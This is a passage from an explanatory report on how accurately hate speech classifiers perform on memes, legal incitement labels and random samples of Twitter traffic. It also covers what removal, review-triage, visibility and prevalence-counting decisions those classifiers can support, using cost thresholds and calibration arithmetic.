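| Same model, trained on labels | 72.2% |
| Same model, trained in three stages | 80.2% |
| ALARM, 72 billion parameters, no training on labels | 75.8% |
| MemeReason, 8 billion parameters, trained | 81.2% |

The three-stage method trains the model first on background knowledge, which the researchers gathered from Wikipedia for each training meme, then on the labels, and finally on the memes it was least sure about. The gain over ordinary training on labels was 8 points on Hateful Memes but less than 1.5 points on two other collections, about misogyny and about LGBTQ+ people, so the method may suit this benchmark better than others. Even the best of these systems gets almost one meme in five wrong, which is far too many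 for ordinary traffic, where most memes are harmless.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the justifications that models write for their labels on memes. Models trained to explain their labels were less accurate than models trained on labels alone. In some cases the label was right but the reasoning was wrong. In others, the models reacted to a keyword or missed coded hate.

The labels also limit these models. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,030 of the memes separately for incivility (a rude tone) and intolerance (an attack on groups or on pluralism). About 6% of the memes were intolerant but civil, and 13% were uncivil but tolerant. Two experts agreed well on both properties (kappa 0.77 and 0.78), but their agreement with a trained non-expert was only 0.37 to 0.42, so people also find memes difficult to judge when they have both the picture and the words.

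When Herrmann and colleagues trained the model LLaVA only on the original labels, its miss rate was 74 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate, so it must have missed at least 74% of the harmful memes. Adding the new labels narrowed the gap to 42 points. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap narrowed from 54 to 28 points.

Results on memes transfer only partly to video, where a model also has to process speech, sound and the order of events. A model that processes images still lacks information about the audience and the circumstances of a post. For example, a picture of the volunteers on the quay would not show that someone had pushed one of them into the water the night before.

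### Can lawyers judge incitement from the text?

A post's audience and timing matter most for incitement, which depends on what the post might lead others to do. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law to judge whether each of 100 hateful tweets about immigrants and women was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. The work took each of them about ten hours, including three to study the laws.

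| | Average kappa | All three say prosecutable | Experts disagree | All three say not prosecutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek law | 0.19 | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Italian law | 0.42 | 9 | 33 | 58 |
| UK law | 0.43 | 8 | 33 | 59 |

The main criterion was whether a tweet incited violence against people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Korre and colleagues report that, without context, the experts found it hard to tell whether a tweet could do so. Two experts did not think that the wording of one tweet, "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", necessarily showed a racial motive. The third considered when the tweet appeared, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged it prosecutable. The experts disagreed about whether to use information from outside the text at all.

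The laws, as well as missing context, contributed to the low agreement. The same experts read the same tweets under all three laws but agreed much less under Greek law. They never saw the threads or accounts, so the experiment cannot show how much that context would have helped. It does show that text-only labels of "incitement" are unreliable even when they come from people with legal training. A classifier trained on such labels would learn guesses about the law that the experts could not make consistently.

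### Matching labels made from the text alone

Annotators who see only the text lack the same information as a text-only classifier. If they all misread a post for that reason, a classifier trained on their labels will probably misread it in the same way. The mistake then counts as correct on the test, and a better classifier that uses the thread would score lower than one that doesn't.

Agreement on text-only labels is therefore a partial test. It shows whether a classifier labels text about as well as people who see only that text, but gives no evidence about the errors that context would reveal. Ljubešić and colleagues note that most hate speech datasets have text-only labels.

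IMSyPP's parity on YouTube comments is stronger evidence because only the annotators could see the thread. Either the models misread too few comments without it to affect the total much, or they made up for those errors elsewhere. The missing thread probably did matter for the violent class.

Labelling in context need not cost much more. Ljubešić and colleagues found that labelling with and without context cost about the same, and they recommend always showing annotators the conversation. But annotators may not read it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowd workers several earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore them, so the researchers showed only the parent comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. A team that already has text-only labels can have annotators relabel a random sample with the thread, then compare the share of labels that change with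 the share that change when annotators relabel posts without it. The difference indicates how many errors the team's accuracy figure leaves out.

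## How accurate are classifiers on ordinary social media traffic?

Most hate speech test sets contain a higher share of hateful posts than ordinary traffic, so they can't be used to measure how a classifier performs on it. That requires a large random sample, because only a few posts in a thousand are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues built such a sample for *HateDay*, and the 2026 audit enlarged it.

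### A random day of Twitter

Both studies start from the 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, which a program collected about ten minutes after they were posted. *HateDay* excludes retweets and uses 20,000 randomly chosen tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). All three annotators gave the same label (hateful, offensive or neutral) to 93.4% of the tweets, but most of those tweets were harmless.

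The 2026 audit has 30,000 randomly sampled tweets per language or country, plus 15,000 from a sample weighted towards tweets that had already attracted likes and replies. Only the random sample can show how common hate is and how well classifiers find it. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, averaged about 0.50 for the three classes.

Annotators often disagreed about the hateful tweets. Among 423 of them, all three annotators had marked 103 as hateful, two of the three had marked another 151, and only one had marked the remaining 169. An average annotator therefore marked 61% of these tweets as hateful. When the annotators disagreed, the final label came from discussion among them or from the lead researcher, who checked every tweet with at least one hate label. This check couldn't catch hateful tweets that all three annotators overlooked, so the true share may be below 61%.

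### How much of the traffic is hateful?

*HateDay* puts the average prevalence of hate at 0.7%, and the audit puts it at 0.29%. The first figure averages all twelve samples and the second only the eight languages, but adding the four countries to the audit's average still gives 0.29% (1,035 hateful tweets in 360,000).

Most of the difference comes from the definition of hate, as it does for the German tweets alone. *HateDay* counted political attacks and a few attacks on occupations and social classes, and the audit did not. English prevalence fell from 0.4% to 0.19%.

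In India, however, politics cannot fully explain the difference. *HateDay* counted 1.7% of Indian tweets as hateful. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of these, or about 0.7% of all Indian tweets. The audit found only 0.56% for all kinds of hate combined. Chance may account for some of the gap, and the lead researcher's corrections may have made the labels stricter.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day in the eight languages, including about 11,000 violent ones (95% interval 7,700 to 15,200). Someone who reads 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see a hateful one every two days and a violent one every three weeks. A feed that promotes posts with many reactions would probably show more.

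The 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages included 60 that were both hateful and violent. Of these, 25 were in Turkish and one was in English, so even a sample of 30,000 English tweets is too small to measure how well a classifier finds violent ones.

Since a program that never flags anything is 99.7% accurate at a prevalence of 0.29%, both studies use average precision instead of accuracy.

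### What average precision measures

To calculate average precision, researchers sort the posts from the highest classifier score to the lowest. At each hateful post they calculate precision, the share of posts so far that are hateful, and then they average these values. If a list has two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, the precisions are 100% and 50%, so average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence of hate, because its precision is roughly the overall share of hateful posts at any point in the list.

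Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded public classifiers for each language, along with Perspective and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They ran them on three kinds of test:

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck's functional tests, short cases that probe known difficulties | 87.2% |
| Existing academic hate speech datasets | 40% |
| The random day | 9.4% |

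Part of the gap arises because hateful posts make up a different share of each dataset. About 69% of HateCheck's English cases are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 69% there and under 1% on the random day. A classifier that finds half of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have a precision of 99% on HateCheck's mixture and 13% at a prevalence of 0.29%.

The 9.4% also averages strong and weak systems. Taking only the best system in each language or country gives 19.9%. This figure is fairer for a team that chooses its classifier carefully, but the team would need its own random sample to know which one to choose.

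Scores on the other tests are a poor guide to that choice, as the English results in *HateDay* show:

| English system | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 52.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| BERTweet classifier | 38.2% | 82.2% | 9.0% |
| DeHateBERT | 48.7% | 75.0% | 7.2% |
| Facebook's RoBERTa classifier | 55.3% | 98.7% | 4.2% |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 47.2% | 74.3% | 2.5% |
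| IMSyPP's English model | 21.7% | 65.9% | 0.6% |

Facebook's classifier was nearly perfect on HateCheck and the best of the six on academic datasets, but on tweets from a random day it scored less than half as high as the BERTweet classifier. The English sample had only about 80 hateful tweets, so the margins of error are wide (±3.5 points for Perspective) and the order of the top three could easily change. In Indonesian, one classifier scored 90.2% on academic datasets and 3.5% on the random day. It had probably been trained on some of that academic data.

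### IMSyPP's English model on random tweets

On its own test set, IMSyPP's English model agreed with annotators as well as they agreed with each other. On the ordinary English tweets in *HateDay*, it scored 0.6% (±0.2 points), only slightly better than the 0.4% or so that a random ranking would score.

Some loss was inevitable because IMSyPP's offensive class includes insults to individuals, politicians and the media, most of which *HateDay* calls merely offensive. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. If a model ranked every offensive or hateful tweet above every neutral one but could not tell offensive tweets from hateful ones, its average precision would be between 5% and 29%, depending on that ratio. A model can therefore have a high agreement score on IMSyPP's four classes and low precision for hate in *HateDay*'s narrower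 sense. The training comments were also all about Covid-19 videos, and about a quarter of the comments in the test set were unacceptable, far more than on Twitter.

But neither the definition nor the change of subject easily explains a score as low as 0.6%. On HateCheck the model did slightly worse than a random ranking, although anything that recognises insults should do better. The cause may be how Tonneau and colleagues scored the model. The model returns four numbers, one for each class, and they do not explain how they turned these into a single hatefulness score. If they used the number for the inappropriate class, which covers vulgar posts that attack nobody, the result would be a poor measure of the model's ability to find hate.

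The 0.6% is therefore weak evidence about how good the model is. A better test would rank the same tweets by the sum of their offensive and violent scores. Until someone does that, the model's parity on YouTube comments is not a good reason to trust it on random tweets.

### The 2026 results by language

For the audit, Tonneau and colleagues ran the public classifiers again, on the larger samples and with the narrower definition of hate. Perspective was the best system in all eight languages:

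| Language | Share of tweets that are hateful, audit | Annotators' Fleiss' kappa, audit | Best average precision, *HateDay* | Best average precision, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.51 | 37.7% | 31% |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.36 | 34.1% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.38 | 14.5% | 21% |
| German | 0.25% | 0.62 | 19.3% | 12% |
| English | 0.19% | 0.42 | 10.1% | 11% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.43 | 10.2% | 8% |
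| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.43 | 11.1% | 8% |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.65 | 6.5% | 2% |

The two columns of scores don't measure progress, because the labels changed between the studies. The Portuguese figures are also based on very few hateful tweets (32 in the audit), so the rise from 14.5% to 21% could be chance.

In *HateDay*, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. No system scored above 50% on both, and the best F1 score was 0.47, for India.

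Even so, the classifiers ranked most hateful tweets near the top. On average, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. If a platform flagged that 3.2%, only about one in 22 flagged tweets would be hateful.

### GPT-5.1

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the tweets to GPT-5.1, with a definition of hate speech and an instruction to treat merely offensive or political posts as harmless. The model had high recall but very low precision. The researchers show these values only as points on a graph. They could not calculate average precision because the model returned a verdict without a score.

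The instructions may have caused some of the false alarms, because they counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards an identity group as hate, whereas Twitter's policy was about direct attacks and incitement. A prompt with a narrower definition might therefore raise precision, but it would have to cut false alarms a great deal. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a model that finds 90% of hateful tweets must wrongly flag fewer than about one in 380 harmless tweets for most of its flags to be correct.

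### Which harmless posts do classifiers flag?

The most common false alarms are offensive posts that don't attack a protected group. In the audit, they made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. A tweet that calls a stranger a rubbish-spewing fool has the swearing and anger of hate speech but doesn't target a protected group. In *HateDay*'s Arabic, English and Portuguese samples, the 50 highest-scoring tweets included more offensive tweets than hateful ones.

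This error matters more on a platform than on a test set because offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones. If there are 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one, and a classifier gives a high score to one offensive tweet in 20, it produces almost one false alarm for every hateful tweet on the platform, whether or not the classifier detects it.

Other false alarms are posts that quote or report hate speech. In one of *HateDay*'s examples, the writer asks whether it was a certain political scientist who had called Ukrainians subhuman, repeating the slur only to ask who said it. Journalists, people who describe abuse they have received and people who argue against it all write such posts, so a platform that removes flagged posts automatically would silence some of the people it means to protect.

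In the audit, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that openly call for the killing of a protected group. They read all 90 matches and judged only five to be real calls for violence, which shows how far words alone can mislead. Phrases this explicit presumably appear mostly when people quote or condemn them.

Some false alarms come from words that are spelled alike. One harmless tweet with a high score complained about emigration, whereas a tweet like "Immigration is a catastrophe" may be hostile to immigrants. For some other high-scoring tweets, mostly replies, the researchers could not decide whether they were hateful without seeing the thread. One such reply says only that illegal migrants "say it themselves".

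### Which hateful posts do they miss?

Tonneau and colleagues studied the hateful tweets that classifiers missed, meaning those outside the 1% of tweets with the highest classifier scores. In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups were more common among these tweets than among hateful tweets in general. The same was true of attacks based on gender in 7 samples. Classifiers were better at finding hate based on religion and race, and they missed more of the tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

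Training data probably explains part of this pattern. Hate about religion makes up a larger share of academic datasets than of the hate on Twitter, while in two thirds of the samples political hate is much rarer in the datasets than on the platform. Across languages and countries, the best classifier tended to do better where the mix of targets in the datasets was closer to the mix in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. English has about 590,000 labelled posts and French about 18,000, yet the best French score was nearly four times the best English score.

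The correlation rests on only twelve data points and does not establish the cause. Perspective was the best system in ten of the twelve samples, and Jigsaw trained it mainly on its own collection of comments, so the mix of targets in academic datasets cannot have determined how well it did. Still, the audit's results fit the explanation. When political attacks stopped counting as hate, hateful English tweets became half as common, which would normally lower average precision. The English score stayed at about 10%, probably because the tweets that dropped out were among the hardest to find.

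### Gaps between languages

In *HateDay*, the best system averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The audit's averages were about 21% and 6%. Scores for English, which has by far the most resources, were lower than those for French and Spanish in both studies.

Neither annotator agreement nor the rarity of hate explains these gaps. In the audit, annotators agreed most on Turkish tweets (kappa 0.65) and least on Spanish ones (0.36), and hate was more common in Turkish than in Spanish, but the best system scored 2% on Turkish and 28% on Spanish. Perspective does not support Turkish, and the only Turkish classifier the researchers found did even worse.

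Results can also differ between countries that share a language. The best average precision in *HateDay* was 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria and 9.1% for Kenya. The Nigerian result came from a classifier built for Nigerian Twitter, whose training labels partly followed the same definition as *HateDay*. Under Twitter's narrower definition, the best system for Nigeria in the audit was Perspective, at 5%, so the Nigerian classifier must have scored no higher than that.

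The change of definition may not be the only reason for such a large fall, because the 30.9% may be a mistake. *HateDay* reports a margin of error of ±1.3 points for the Nigerian classifier, which is implausibly narrow for a sample with about 60 hateful tweets. Perspective's margin on the same sample was ±6.5 points.

### How far do the results extend?

One day of tweets is a narrow basis for general claims. A terrorist attack, an election or a football final changes both how much hate people post and whom they attack. The tweets also date from 2022, before Twitter was sold and became X, and hostile slang has changed since. The prevalence figures may not hold for X today or for other platforms. It is safer to conclude that classifiers have low precision when hate is rare, because this depends mainly on arithmetic.

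Both studies tested only text, and only systems that outsiders can use. Platforms have private classifiers and can also use a user's history, the conversation and reports from other users, so their results may be better. Outsiders cannot check whether they are, because platforms seldom publish detailed accuracy figures for their classifiers.

The results are also dated, because the strongest language model tested was GPT-5.1 and newer models are considerably more capable. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four recent models had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 to 0.97 on HateCheck, a set of constructed examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases a model recognises and the share of harmless cases it passes. If both shares were 0.96 on Twitter and 0.29% of tweets were hateful, only about one flagged tweet in 15 would be hateful. The models would probably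 do better than that, because HateCheck's harmless cases are deliberately tricky and most tweets are not.

Models with high averages on such tests can also give inconsistent verdicts. When the same study changed only the group named in a hateful sentence, the verdict flipped in 10.5% of the sentence templates for the model Hy4 and in 0.9% for MiniMax.

There is less evidence on real posts from 2026. *HateDay* and its extension remain the main tests on random samples. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* used GPT-4o-mini to screen the 2,000 most reposted English posts on Bluesky from the first four months of the year, and GPT-4o to recheck the ones it flagged. The researchers read the twelve posts that remained, accepted three as hateful, considered three borderline and rejected six, some because they were irony or political commentary. Widely shared posts are not ordinary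 traffic, and both models are old, but the false alarms resemble those on Twitter.

According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API, the system that did best in these tests, will close after December 31, 2026, and its operators will not help users move to another service. Researchers will then be unable to repeat the tests with it. The loss will matter more in some languages than in others. In *HateDay*, the best open-source classifier scored 9.0% against Perspective's 10.1% in English and was slightly ahead in German, but it scored 16.0% against 37.7% in French, 11.6% against 34.1% in Spanish, and 3.1% against 14.5% in Portuguese. A newer language model may be able to replace Perspective, but a team that switches to one will need to test it on a random sample of its own traffic, labeled by humans.

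## Which decisions can an imperfect classifier support?

Even the best public classifiers raise many false alarms for every hateful post they find in ordinary traffic. How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. A platform that deletes the post wrongly silences someone, while one that sends it to a human reviewer takes up about half a minute of the reviewer's time. Researchers who only want to count hate speech can tolerate many individual errors if they know how often each kind occurs.

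### Automatic removal

A platform that removes posts without human review can delete a harmless post or leave a hateful one up. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule for weighing such errors, which is to take the action with the lower expected cost. Suppose a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed post, so the costs are 4 and 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a post has a probability *p* of being hateful, removing it has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − *p*) and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.8. For a post at 0.7, removal would cost 1.2 and inaction 0.7, so the post should stay. At 0.9, the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, so it should go. In general:

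threshold = cost of a wrong removal ÷ (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a missed post)

The formula is easy to misapply. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, includes an example with error costs of 1 and 5. It cites Elkan for a threshold of 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.

The harm from a mistake can vary from post to post. Elkan points out that a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent. Similarly, a platform that thinks missing a death threat is four times as bad as wrongly removing a post should remove any post with more than a 20% chance of being a death threat.

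The ratio of four to one is an assumption, and people may not share it. In *How do you feel?* (2023), Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues asked social media users to rate a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. On the scale the researchers preferred, which 68 people used, a wrongly flagged harmless tweet scored −17 and a missed hateful tweet −28. Correct decisions scored +18 for hateful tweets and +36 for harmless ones. The researchers conclude that users mind wrong flags more than missed hate, but the scores in their table show the opposite.

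If only the mistakes count, these scores give a threshold of 0.37. Elkan advises measuring all four outcomes from the same baseline, which raises the threshold to 0.53 because a wrong flag then also loses the +36 for leaving a harmless tweet alone. If the table swaps the two kinds of mistake and the text is right, the two thresholds are 0.63 and 0.65. All four thresholds are well below 0.8, but a small group's ratings of an imaginary platform are a weak basis for a removal policy.

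### Are the scores real probabilities?

The cost rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, so that 80% of the posts that score 0.8 are hateful, and likewise for every other score. Raw scores are often miscalibrated. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) cites findings that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Developers can correct this by having people label posts from across the range of scores and fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the observed share of hateful posts. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve.

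A curve fitted to one collection of posts can be badly wrong on another, because the probability that a post is hateful depends on how common hate is. Elkan derives the correction. In terms of odds, which are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), it is:

new odds = old odds × (hateful posts per harmless post in the new data) ÷ (hateful posts per harmless post in the old data)

Suppose a classifier calibrated on a dataset in which half the examples were hateful gives a tweet a score of 0.8. On that dataset, the score corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that the tweet is hateful. At the 0.29% prevalence in the 2026 Twitter audit, there is about one hateful tweet for every 344 others, so the odds fall to 0.012 to 1 and the probability to just over 1%. At that prevalence, a tweet would need a score above 0.999 to have an 80% probability of being hateful.

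This correction assumes that hateful and harmless posts each look the same in both datasets, and they often don't. Lammerts and colleagues trained three classifiers on one Twitter dataset, calibrated the two that were neural networks, and tested all three on tweets from the same dataset and from a similar one. Accuracy fell from about 0.85 on the first to between 0.62 and 0.65 on the second. The researchers then calculated when to accept a classifier's decision and when to send the tweet to a person, counting only the harm from mistakes and from waiting for a human decision. On tweets from the original dataset, the best policy sent 20% to 32% to a person, and the classifiers were right on about 93% of the rest. On tweets from the similar dataset, it sent at least 98% to a person, because the classifiers made so many confident mistakes that almost none of their decisions were worth accepting.

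That result depends on how the researchers counted benefits. When they also gave credit for correct decisions, using the survey's high scores, the best policy was to accept all or nearly all the classifier's decisions, even on unfamiliar tweets, where more than a third of the decisions were wrong. Few platforms would defend that policy, so the survey scores probably overstate the value of a routine correct decision.

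A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but not for a particular group. Suppose that 85% of the posts scoring 0.85 are hateful, and that a quarter of the posts with this score come from speakers of a dialect that the classifier handles badly. If 95% of the other posts are hateful, only 55% of the dialect posts are. A platform with a threshold of 0.8 would remove all of these posts, and 45% of the dialect posts removed would be removed wrongly. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) warns that such systematic errors can damage users' trust for a long time, especially among creators from marginalised groups, and mentions the wrongful removal of content about disability. Moving the threshold does not easily fix the problem. *HateBuffer* (2025) observes that reducing wrong removals often increases missed hate, and vice versa, particularly when the errors fall unevenly on different groups.

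*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch's automatic chat filter, AutoMod, found that the filter rarely blocked harmless messages. Most of the harmless messages it did block came from a test set full of swearing, and nearly 73% of the wrongly blocked messages in that set contained profanity.

Public classifiers can support little automatic removal. If wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as leaving a hateful one up, a calibrated classifier should remove only posts with a probability of being hateful above 0.8, and more than 80% of those posts would be hateful. The 2026 audit found low precision on random tweets, even among the highest-scoring ones, so a properly calibrated version of these classifiers would remove almost nothing. A stronger classifier could remove more, but its operators would have to show that at least four in five of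 the posts just above the threshold are hateful, because an average over all removed posts could hide a higher error rate there.

### Ranking posts for human review

Triage requires much less of a classifier, because the classifier only has to put hateful posts near the top of the queue. Half of the hateful tweets in the audit were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewers who read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages. To catch more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10%, or 5.1 million tweets a day in English alone. That would take about 6,400 people, each reading 800 tweets a day.

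For the audit, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a cheaper approach that aims to reduce how many people see hate, rather than to find every hateful tweet. It works as follows:

1. The best public classifier for the language gives each tweet a score between 0 and 1.
2. The simulation multiplies the score by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes the tweet received in its first ten minutes.
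3. Moderators review the tweets with the highest results. Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read each tweet, so one moderator's daily work is enough to settle about 267 tweets.
4. The simulation treats every hateful tweet that moderators review as successfully moderated. The share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to these tweets is the exposure prevented.

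To represent current staffing, the researchers used the number of moderators per language that X, formerly Twitter, reported in October 2023, and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. With that workforce, moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with reported numbers. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German, and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

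The researchers also calculated what it would cost to do much better. They assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English, adjusted for local prices in other languages, and compared the total with Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| Annual cost as a share of revenue | English | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure, three reviewers per tweet | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure, one reviewer per tweet | 0.4% | 2.6% |
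| Review 80% of hateful tweets, three reviewers per tweet | 8.2% | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets, one reviewer per tweet | 2.7% | 5.5% |

English accounts for about half of the tweets in the eight languages but only a sixth of the cost of preventing 80% of exposure. Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers rank tweets badly, account for much of the remaining cost.

Preventing exposure to hateful tweets usually costs less than finding the tweets, because few of them attract attention. About 67% of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of all engagement. In German, however, preventing 80% of exposure would cost $20.7 million a year, while reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets would cost $13.6 million. The two estimates come from different samples, each with few hateful tweets, so the German figures may partly reflect chance.

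### Would the reviewers decide correctly?

The simulation's most doubtful assumption is that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read. The audit's three annotators, whose kappa was 0.50, individually marked an average of only 61% of the hateful tweets, and their majority vote identified 60%.

If moderators perform like the annotators and a majority of three decides, the simulated reduction in exposure falls from 80% to about 48%, and the reduction under current staffing falls from 24.5% to about 15%. Hiring more moderators would not restore the 80% reduction, because they would prevent only about 60% of exposure even if they read every tweet on the platform.

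One reviewer would catch about as much hate as a majority of three, at a third of the cost. The extra reviewers mainly prevent wrong removals. The audit's published results do not show how often a single annotator wrongly marked a harmless tweet as hateful, but suppose it happens 2% of the time and the three reviewers make these mistakes independently. In a queue of 1,000 tweets from the top 3.2%, about 45 are hateful, and the results are:

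| Who decides | Hateful tweets removed | Harmless tweets removed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 28 | 19 |
| Majority of three | 27 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 45 | 56 |

The last row shows reviewers removing all 45 hateful tweets only because the audit has no record of hateful tweets that all three annotators missed. Reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority would probably remove more than one harmless tweet.

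A fourth option is to have a more experienced person decide whenever the three disagree, as the audit did with its own labels. That would catch more hate without removing 56 harmless tweets, but it adds work that the cost estimates leave out. Tonneau and colleagues argue that several independent reviews, training and clear guidelines can keep human errors low. Training and guidelines may well help, but adding reviewers alone would not help with the 40% of hateful tweets that only one annotator in three recognised, because a larger panel would probably vote to leave most of them up.

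Real moderators might also do better than the annotators, who saw only the text of each tweet. Moderators can look at the thread and the account if they have time, though the simulation allows them 36 seconds per tweet.

The simulation also uses the same ten minutes of engagement both to rank the tweets and to measure how much exposure moderation prevents, even though that engagement has already happened by the time the tweets are ranked. The result depends on early engagement being a good predictor of later engagement, which the researchers could not test. A tweet with no engagement in the ten minutes scores zero and goes to the bottom of the queue, however hateful it is. If an account with many followers shares it an hour later, the simulation doesn't count the added exposure. A real platform could keep updating the ranking, but some people would still see the tweet before a moderator did.

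Other simplifications, such as leaving out management, training and infrastructure, make the estimated cost too low. The 2023 staffing figures come after large job cuts, so Twitter probably had more moderators in 2022, the year of these tweets. Platforms' private classifiers and user reports should also improve the ranking. On balance, the simulation gives good evidence that ranking saves a lot of work, and that English and German need far fewer moderators per tweet than Arabic. The 80% figure is better read as the share of exposure that reaches a reviewer in time than as the share that moderation would prevent.

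### Reduced visibility, warnings and prompts

Platforms can also show a post to fewer people or put a warning on it. These measures do less harm than removing it when the post is harmless, so they can be justified at a lower probability, but they also prevent less harm when the post is hateful. A measure that prevents harm *B* when the post is hateful and does harm *C* when it is harmless is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the post is hateful, is above *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

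The values below are invented for illustration. They keep the earlier assumption that a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed post:

| Measure | Harm prevented if hateful (*B*) | Harm done if harmless (*C*) | Better than doing nothing | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.2 | 0.1 | above 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Reduced visibility | 0.7 | 0.5 | above 0.42 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
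| Removal | 1 | 4 | above 0.80 | above 0.92 |

A platform that can reduce a post's visibility should therefore require a higher probability before removing it. At a probability of 0.85, removal is better than doing nothing, but reducing visibility is better still, because it prevents most of the harm with much less risk to a harmless author. The extra protection that removal provides is worth the risk only above 0.92.

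Even these milder measures need better precision than public classifiers have on most of the posts they flag. About one in 22 of the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets is hateful. A measure is worth applying to all of them only if it does more than 21 times as much good on a hateful tweet as harm on a harmless one. Reduced visibility is unlikely to meet that standard. A prompt asking people to reconsider a post before publishing it might, since it delays a harmless author by only a few seconds. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues cite research in which such prompts helped to curb hate speech.

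Another drawback of reducing a post's visibility is that its author may never find out. People whose posts are removed can complain, and the platform can learn of some of the classifier's errors from their complaints. If a post reaches fewer readers, its author may assume that nobody was interested. A platform that prefers reduced visibility because its errors seem less harmful should tell authors when it is applied, or regularly have people check a random sample of the affected posts.

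### Counting hate speech

Researchers who want to know how common hate speech is do not need every label to be right, but they cannot just count the flagged posts, because false alarms and misses rarely cancel out.

If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the count. They need its recall and its specificity, the share of harmless posts that it leaves alone. The flagged posts are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

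flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 2.2% of posts, its recall is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.98. The true share is then (0.022 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.002 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.26%. Most of the flags are false alarms, and the estimate rests on the small remainder, so it is extremely sensitive to the specificity:

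| Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.89% |
| 0.980 | 0.26% |
| 0.979 | 0.13% |
| 0.978 | 0% |
| 0.977 | −0.13% |

A change of one in a thousand halves the estimate, and slightly larger errors produce a negative share, which researchers would report as zero. Even if they labeled about 300,000 harmless posts, enough to measure a specificity of 0.98 to within 0.0005 either way, the margin of error on the true share would be about 0.06 percentage points. Counting the hateful posts in a random sample of 300,000 without the classifier would reduce the margin to about 0.02 points, so that method is better for a single count of something this rare.

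Wu and Resnick suggest that the classifier is better used to choose which posts people label. Researchers divide the posts into groups by score, label a random sample from each group and weight each group's results by its size. They label a larger share of the high-scoring posts because those labels vary most. If the groups are the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets and the rest, and prevalence and ranking match the Twitter audit, the best design takes about 15% of the labels from the top group. It needs about a third fewer labels than a simple random sample for the same margin of error, and more groups would reduce the number further.

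A classifier is especially useful when researchers want to repeat a count every week without new labels, but they must then assume that some property of the classifier stays the same. Wu and Resnick distinguish two such assumptions. The correction above assumes stable error rates, which means that recall and specificity do not change. The alternative is to assume a stable calibration curve, which means that a post with a given score is as likely to be hateful as before.

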